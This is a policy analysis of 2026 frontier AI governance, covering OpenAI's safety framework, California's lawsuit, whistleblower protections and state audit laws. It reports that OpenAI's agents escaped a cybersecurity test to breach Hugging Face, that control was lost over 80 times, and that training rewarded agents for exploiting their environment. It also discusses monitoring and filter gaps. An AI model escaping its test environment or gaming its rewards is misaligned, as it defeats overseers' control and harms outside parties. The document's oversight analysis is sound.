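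In August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treated the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that OpenAI also said Astra was not involved in the breach.

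On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and called it "the first model we are designating at this level". This implies that the company had not rated the July models Critical, but it does not settle whether they met the definition. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally compared the research prototype with the definition of Critical, or what it would have concluded.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever carried out the halt it had pledged. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, has a section on "resuming frontier training", so some training had evidently stopped. The company may have stopped it to honour the pledge or simply to repair its security.

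### The missing safeguards again

The July breach also weakened the defence OpenAI had used in February. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, and the agents reportedly operated on their own for days. If that counted as long-range autonomy, both of OpenAI's conditions for misalignment safeguards seemed to be met, and Johnston asked "where are the safeguards now".

OpenAI could answer that the rule covers large-scale internal deployment, and that a test is not deployment. It could also argue that a test of a model's full abilities has to run without the usual protections. The second argument works for filters that block hacking, since they would lower the model's score. It works less well for monitoring, which can, without affecting the score, alert staff when agents leave the test. OpenAI later estimated that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team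 more than a day before the breach.

The first argument may be correct as a reading of the framework, but it would leave a large gap in the rule by exempting tests that developers run with safeguards off. European law may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the research prototype. The article also highlights OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, which is the kind of problem that misalignment safeguards should catch.

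Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A developer that expects an overhead that large has a reason to prefer a reading of its rules under which the safeguards aren't required.

### California's lawsuit

State officials were more active after July than in February. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served its own subpoena at the end of September.

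On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

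OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). In a separate suit brought by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names not only OpenAI but also Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies.

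The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares. On the nuisance claim, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was reasonable, whatever its framework required. The court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for financial penalties.

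The Preparedness Framework could still matter in court because the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies". If the state relies on the framework to prove this, a judge may have to interpret it. OpenAI will have a chance to contest the allegations. Even if the state wins, the court might never decide whether the July models reached the framework's Critical threshold or whether the safeguards OpenAI left out in February were required.

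### When the author of a rule interprets it

The February dispute was about adherence, and the two sides agreed on many of the facts. OpenAI had treated the model as High and did not claim to have adequate misalignment safeguards for internal use. The two sides disagreed about whether the rule applied, so more test results or better access to the company's records would not have ended the argument.

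OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose the autonomy tests on which its interpretation depended. Its own advisory group confirmed the result. When each dispute arose, no outside body had issued a binding interpretation of the rule in question.

Letting OpenAI interpret its own rule has some merit. OpenAI knows what risk it had in mind, and frameworks written for a fast-changing technology will contain mistakes. A company that has to follow every badly drafted sentence literally may spend money on safeguards that do little good.

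But outsiders can rely only on what a company has published. OpenAI first explained its reading in the system card of the model that benefited from it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI was clarifying the rule or changing it. A developer could also call a change a clarification to avoid SB 53's duty to justify material changes to its framework.

The Midas Project's complaint about timing therefore seems right. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, partly because the insurer wrote it and could have made it clearer. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to find ambiguities before they know which model will benefit.

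## Employees as a check on inadequate safeguards, 2025 to 2026

Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. No regulator or outside evaluator could have objected at the time, because only people inside the company knew there was a decision to make.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly said the fast pace of testing was necessary to keep releases on schedule. Representative Greg Casar, who led the letter, had already written to OpenAI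 about the breach, and the lawmakers complained that the company's answer, dated 31 August, did not mention the warnings.

Staff can also know about weaknesses that a test of the product would miss. An outside red team attacking Anthropic's public models in late 2025 would have found the biological filters running normally. The filters were off for contractors, but only someone who looked at an internal setting or was one of the contractors could have learned this.

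### Who can report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain whistleblower disclosures, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such disclosures. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death after a developer loses control of a model.

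That definition clearly includes someone who tests biological filters. It probably leaves out a salesperson who hears that a customer has bypassed the filters, and perhaps an infrastructure engineer who notices that they aren't running. It would also exclude most of the contractors with unfiltered access to Anthropic's models, because it covers only employees.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a catastrophic risk that puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The employee can take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

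SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report legal violations to government agencies or to certain people inside the company. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, the general law should protect an infrastructure engineer who reports a broken promise about filters. But the engineer could not rely on SB 53's separate protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

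Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. This could matter a good deal in a company where executives approve the safeguards, because a board that hears only from those executives may never learn that the company's experts disagreed.

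### A weak filter that breaks no promise

The case is harder when an engineer thinks a filter is too weak but the company has done everything its framework requires. At the invented company whose filter stopped 64% of dangerous requests against a pass mark of 60%, the engineer has no violation of SB 53 to report.

The danger wording could still protect the engineer, since it does not require the company to have broken any rule. Current and former staff of frontier AI companies had asked for such protection in a 2024 open letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

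But SB 53's wording narrows the protection. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so a weak filter that threatened fewer than 50 people would probably not count. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so the company could argue that the answers getting past its filter were already in textbooks.

The danger must also be "specific and substantial". An engineer could describe a specific danger after finding a jailbreak that produces instructions for a known pathogen and having a biologist confirm that they would work. It would be harder to do so based only on a belief that the company should demand 99.5% instead of 99%. The statute also gives no figure for "substantial". If the weak filter leaves a 0.1% chance a year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year.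 One lawyer could call that substantial because of the deaths, while another could say that a 0.1% chance is too remote.

The table gives a likely reading of five invented reports by a covered employee.

| What the employee reports | Violation of SB 53? | Specific and substantial danger? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework promises filters on all traffic, but they are off for contractors | Yes | Possibly |
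| The system card claims 99%, but tests found 80% | Yes | Possibly |
| The company kept its promises, but one jailbreak reliably produces working weapon instructions | No | Probably |
| The company kept its promises, but its pass mark should be 99.5% instead of 99% | No | Probably not, without evidence of what the difference would lead to |
| The model helps with small-scale fraud | No | No |

The engineer doesn't have to be right, since SB 53 requires only reasonable cause. The company's own announcement that the model is above a biological threshold, if it has made one, should help show that the risk is foreseeable. But a company that applied its safeguards as a precaution could answer that nobody has established the danger.

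The law lets employees use the anonymous channel if they believe "in good faith" that the company's activities present such a danger, but it protects them against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still be unprotected if the company identified them.

### What happens after a report

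An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a demanding standard for the developer, which will usually hold most of the evidence about its own motives.

The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, such as blocking a dismissal. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay reasonable legal fees. SB 53's $1 million penalties do not apply to retaliation, so the cost to a large developer may be modest unless the employee gets damages under another law.

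These protections cover the person who makes the report, but SB 53 does much less to make anyone act on the report. The attorney general may pass it on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but has no duty to investigate. If a safeguard is weak but the company has complied with SB 53, the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under that law. The report might still help the state bring a claim under another law, such as public nuisance law.

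### Protection in Illinois, the EU and Congress

The Illinois Whistleblower Act, which covers employers in general, is broader than SB 53 in some respects. Since January 2025 it has protected employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to a government agency or a supervisor. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people. An engineer in Chicago who reports a concern about a filter would therefore be more likely to be protected than one in San Francisco, but the large frontier developers do most of their work outside Illinois.

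Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, has applied to such reports since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, usually after the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger.

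For an engineer reporting a weak filter, the main difference between EU and Californian law is the developer's duty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a report that a filter leaves too much risk can also allege a breach, whereas in California the same report describes lawful conduct. An engineer in San Francisco could send evidence to Brussels, but would probably depend on American law for protection against a Californian employer.

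The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address the engineer's problem more directly. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could therefore be protected for arguing that a company's existing safeguards were a poor response to the danger.

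| | SB 53 | Illinois Whistleblower Act | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Broader version in force since January 2025 | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Safety staff | Employees generally | Employees, contractors and others with work-related information | Employees and contractors |
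| Lawful but dangerous safeguards | Only if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Only if the report concerns a breach of EU law, which includes the duty to mitigate | Yes, if the response to a substantial and specific danger is inadequate |

None of the four defines an inadequate safeguard. A court could decide a retaliation claim without settling whether the safeguards were inadequate, because it would only have to ask whether the employee reasonably or honestly believed they were.

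### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs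 to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of a press report about a less easily monitored design behind the Astra model, and wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs allowed. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from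 documents before sharing them.

OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that it fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

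The disagreement about METR matters most for outside checks on safeguards. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when it spoke to Forlini.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask an employee to work closely with an evaluator and still object to what the employee shared or how. OpenAI also has good reason to protect its model designs, which would be valuable to competitors and perhaps to hostile governments. But the company has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the researchers broke a clear rule. The researchers say internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation, which would make it hard to know exactly where the limits were.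 The deleted messages also make it harder to tell who is right.

SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if Korbak's account is accurate. All three could plausibly count as covered employees, but the law does not name METR or Redwood as recipients of protected disclosures. Concerns the researchers raised with their managers could qualify if they met the law's test for a danger or violation. The researchers would then have to show that raising those concerns contributed to their dismissals. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The researchers do not make this legal claim in their letter.

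This gap is serious because outside evaluators often depend on staff to tell them which records exist and where the weak points are. Staff who worry that saying too much could get them fired may answer the evaluator's questions and volunteer nothing else.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they had worked with at OpenAI were now afraid to speak, and that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three have an obvious interest in this interpretation, and nobody has measured how OpenAI's staff reacted. But the effect they describe could occur even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because cautious employees who can't tell which conduct led to a dismissal will avoid anything that might have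 caused it.

By publishing clear rules for staff who work with outside evaluators, as the researchers also asked, OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases. The House Democrats went further and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. A promise that broad would be hard for any company to make, because safety information can include instructions for defeating the company's filters. Adding approved evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients would be more practical.

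### Whether disclosures have changed safeguards

It is hard to find a public case in which an employee's disclosure led a developer to strengthen a particular safeguard or delay a release. The reported warnings at OpenAI did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, and the company improved its monitoring only afterwards.

Public warnings have had a clearer effect on politics. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules within days. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify while the city was considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon's warning was about the direction of the whole industry and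 did not identify a specific filter for any company to fix.

The lack of publicly known successes is only weak evidence that internal warnings fail. If an engineer reports a gap in a filter and the company fixes it the same day, newspapers have no story. A warning that executives ignore is much more likely to become public, especially after an accident.

California will have slightly better evidence from January 2027, when the attorney general must begin publishing a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, anonymised and combined. The summary could show whether people use the law, but it does not have to cover what developers changed in response, and it will leave out reports made only through a company's internal channel. Requiring large developers to publish how many internal reports they received, and how many led to a change in safeguards, would fill part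 of that gap and take little effort.

### Where an employee's evidence runs out

Employees are most useful as a check when a company withholds facts. In its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company answered the office's subpoenas with public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may dispute that description. An employee who had seen the full incident records could tell investigators which documents to ask for and whether the redactions hid trade secrets or embarrassing mistakes.

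An employee can also reveal how a company reached its decision. A company can publish a finding that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk without disclosing that the people who tested them disagreed. If three of five experts wanted to delay the release, that would matter to the AI Office and to a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

Disagreement among the experts wouldn't establish where the limit should be, because they could agree on every test result and differ only about how much risk to accept. Safety staff know more than most people about how often a filter fails, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. An employee with the test results can prove a company's claim is false if it reports that a filter works 99% of the time when its tests found 80%. But if the company honestly reports 80%, the employee can only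 argue that this is too low, and SB 53 sets no figure for the attorney general to compare it with.

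## Audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia, 2026

From 2028, Illinois will give outside auditors a right to see records that mostly only a developer's own staff can see today. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Virginia ordered a study in the spring of 2026, and California passed two laws about AI auditors that September.

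Apart from the audit, the Illinois law closely resembles California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (DLA Piper, 2026). A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering the same ten matters. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But an auditor can verify that a developer kept its commitments without verifying that its safeguards are adequate.

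### Who can audit, and what they can see

In May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators tightened the wording a week later, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor does not need a licence. The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice.

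The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. The act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer. It is unclear whether selling the developer other services, such as consulting, would count as a financial interest.

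The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the act requires it to publish. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because a leaked list of working jailbreaks would be dangerous, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to check months of logs.

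The act gives auditors access to materials but does not mention access to models. An auditor might argue that sending test requests to the model is the only way to confirm that its filters are running, and the developer might reply that the logs are enough. The act provides no way to settle that disagreement. But the auditor's report must describe the nature of the information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell if the auditor saw only paperwork.

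Staff who talk to the auditor have no clear protection either. The act's whistleblower section, like California's, lists who can receive protected disclosures, and auditors are not on the list.

### What the auditor has to find

Law firms have described the Illinois audit differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes an audit of compliance with "the Illinois law", while FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes one of compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a safety audit of frontier AI models.

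The statute requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10. Besides the framework, Section 10 requires transparency reports when models are released and summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans false statements. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours, register with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. Nothing requires the auditor to test a model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls it an "annual compliance audit", which is probably the most accurate short description.

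The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there are material deviations, the report must explain them and recommend improvements to the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". The act does not require recommendations for better safeguards.

The act does not define "substantially", but the word presumably allows small lapses that don't defeat a rule's purpose. The table applies the test to five cases. The first two resemble Anthropic's past lapses, and the rest are invented.

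| Case | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| The developer finishes a round of tests three days late | Substantial compliance |
| The framework promises filters on all traffic, but contractors go unfiltered for eleven months | Material deviation |
| The framework accepts filters that stop 60% of dangerous requests, and they stop 64% | Substantial compliance |
| The framework requires filters to stop 99.5%, and they stop 99% | Probably a material deviation |
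| The developer reports a deadly incident a week late | Outside the audit, unless the framework also promised to meet the deadline |

The auditor checks whether each filter does what its developer promised, so the one that stops 64% of dangerous requests passes, while the one that stops 99% probably fails.

### Whether any of the text reaches sufficiency

A framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before release. The auditor can check that the description exists and that the review took place, but no provision requires checking whether the review reached the right conclusion.

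The duty to comply with the framework could widen the audit, because some frameworks contain their own test of sufficiency. OpenAI's, for example, requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized", and an auditor can't confirm that OpenAI met this test without judging how much risk is left. OpenAI could answer that the framework leaves this judgement to the company. On that reading, the auditor would check only that the Safety Advisory Group saw the evidence and made a finding.

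The act does not make clear which reading is correct. A developer can avoid the problem by rewriting its test as a procedure, such as "our safety group will decide whether the risks are acceptable". Audits could therefore lead developers to adopt frameworks that commit them to less.

TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators in May that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance, according to CNHI. The objection has some merit when a developer's framework is vague, but much less when the framework contains a number. Developers could therefore make audits less subjective by writing clearer commitments.

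The ban on misleading statements could also lead an auditor to assess whether safeguards are adequate. If a developer announces that they are, an auditor checking compliance with Section 10 may have to consider whether the announcement was misleading. As in California, though, a developer can avoid this by claiming less.

The report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, the procedures that make sure people do what the company has decided. The assessment must cover whether the company has given the responsible senior staff enough power to do their job. The auditor does have to judge quality here. At OpenAI in July 2026, for example, an auditor might have asked who had the authority to keep cybersecurity tests suspended after agents took control of an internal service. The answer could show that the wrong people were deciding, but not how much risk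 they should have accepted.

The Illinois law is better read as requiring the auditor to check whether the developer assessed its risks as promised, without having to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Section 10 defines the audit in these narrower terms. Section 17, which covers when a developer can comply with federal rules instead, says those rules must require audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audits. That phrase could suggest that the legislature expected auditors to examine the quality of the risk assessment itself, but it only sets a condition for federal rules.

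### Publication and penalties

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report names the people who worked on the audit, describes their methods and any conflicts of interest, and carries the lead auditor's signature.

The developer makes the redactions, under much the same rules as in California, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact what they see. Officials might therefore never see the most important passage unless a formal investigation uncovers it.

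The first reports may take a while. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so early auditors will have little history to examine, and the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit is a violation, and only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But the report could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework, which carries a penalty. The Illinois law is a clear improvement on SB 53, which has no regular check on whether developers keep their promises.

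### California's voluntary scheme

Neither of the two AI audit laws that California's Governor Newsom signed in September contains a standard for safeguards, although MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) summarised them as "first-in-the-nation standards". The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving independent verification organisations. These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them.

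The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved organisations will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising their standards and methods. The agency will write procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

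SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show a favourable audit to a jury as evidence of reasonable care, but the victim could still argue that the auditor asked the wrong questions.

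SB 813 came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, according to an analysis in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Earlier drafts went much further. In the 2025 version, private bodies would have certified AI models under plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. They could also have withdrawn a model's certificate. A certified developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

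That draft addressed whether safeguards were sufficient, but largely left the private bodies to decide. The attorney general would have approved each body and set minimum requirements for its plan, but could not have modified the plan, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A body that wanted more clients would have had reason to propose lenient limits. A later version, analysed for the California Assembly, would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" alongside audits of legal compliance. The final law dropped both ideas. An approved organisation could still assess whether a model's safeguards are sufficient if a developer asked, but the law does not define "sufficient".

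The second law creates a register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules, which are in some respects more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for a year after the audit.

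AB 1405 also requires the auditor to report any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. That would make it harder for a developer to present a limited check as a thorough one. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register.

Like the Illinois audit, this kind of audit is about adherence, and the report must describe whether the company followed its own internal safety protocols. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires developers to have an audit, so for frontier developers in California the register will mostly regulate audits they choose to buy.

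### Virginia's study

Virginia's HB 797 would originally have licensed verification organisations through the state's information technology agency (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). The governor approved a much narrower version on 8 April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). It only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible, with a report due by 1 November (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026).

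The commission must consider whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics to determine levels of risk". That is the right place to start, because a licensed verifier that cannot measure risk could do little more than check paperwork. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

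The table compares the four laws.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a large frontier developer need an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No | No |
| How does the state check auditors? | It doesn't approve them in advance | It can approve verification organisations | Auditors must register from 2029 | It has ordered a study |
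| What effect does an audit have? | It can provide evidence of a broken promise | It is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm | None specified | None |

### Levels of assurance and depth of access

Readers can't judge an audit opinion without knowing how much work went into it. American accountants distinguish three kinds of engagement. In an examination, they gather enough evidence to be highly confident in their conclusion. In a review, they do less work and report only whether anything they saw suggests a problem. In the third kind, they carry out agreed checks and report the results without drawing an overall conclusion.

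The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it does not state how confident an auditor must be. Two developers could publish similar findings of substantial compliance even if one's auditor spent six months inside the company and the other's spent a week reading documents.

Suppose people can reach a developer's models in 200 ways, such as through apps, business accounts and contractor platforms, and the biological filters are off for one of them. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding the gap. An auditor who can read the settings for all 200 should find it, unless the settings wrongly show those filters as on.

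In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for frontier AI audits. It runs from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The table illustrates the general idea for a biological filter but does not reproduce their levels.

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor could establish | What could still go wrong |
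|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer's statements are complete and consistent | The statements could be false |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the tests took place and who approved the results | The records could omit a route with no filter |
| Live settings, usage logs and the model itself | Whether the filters cover every route and how well they work | The developer could change them after the audit |
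| The same systems, continuously | Whether a filter fails between formal audits | The developer could still accept too much risk |

An evaluator who works permanently inside the company could have the deepest access in the table. The Illinois act seems to guarantee access close to that in the second row. An auditor might get live settings and logs by showing that they are reasonably necessary.

Deeper access makes an auditor more confident about the facts, but it doesn't set a limit on risk. Ball's proposal for private governance, like the 2025 draft of SB 813, would let approved private bodies set the standard as well as check it. They would then judge whether safeguards are sufficient, but, as with the pass mark in a technical standard, they would also decide how much danger the public has to accept.

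### Who pays the auditor

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

Andersen's example shows that a bad audit can destroy an auditor, but fear of this did not prevent its bad audit of Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, even though its fee did not formally depend on a favourable opinion.

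Frontier AI auditors could depend on each client more than large accounting firms do. If clients are of equal size, an accounting firm with 1,000 of them loses 0.1% of its income when one leaves, while an AI auditor with five would lose 20%. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need an Illinois audit, so a specialist firm can't easily replace a lost client. The ban on payment for results does little to reduce this dependence, because the developer can hire another auditor the next year.

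After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work is a small step in the same direction. Illinois could go further by having the state choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it could collect audit fees that way too. The state could also let developers choose from an approved list, since they might object that officials would pick auditors who don't understand the technology.

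### Auditing without accepted criteria

Auditors of frontier safeguards have no rules comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use. When legislators were considering AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance warned that the AI audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Illinois avoids much of this problem by using the developer's own framework as the audit criteria, which works if the framework is specific. Accounting standards generally require criteria to be clear enough that different competent auditors would reach similar conclusions. "No successful attack by 59 skilled testers" would probably meet that requirement, but "sufficiently minimized" probably would not.

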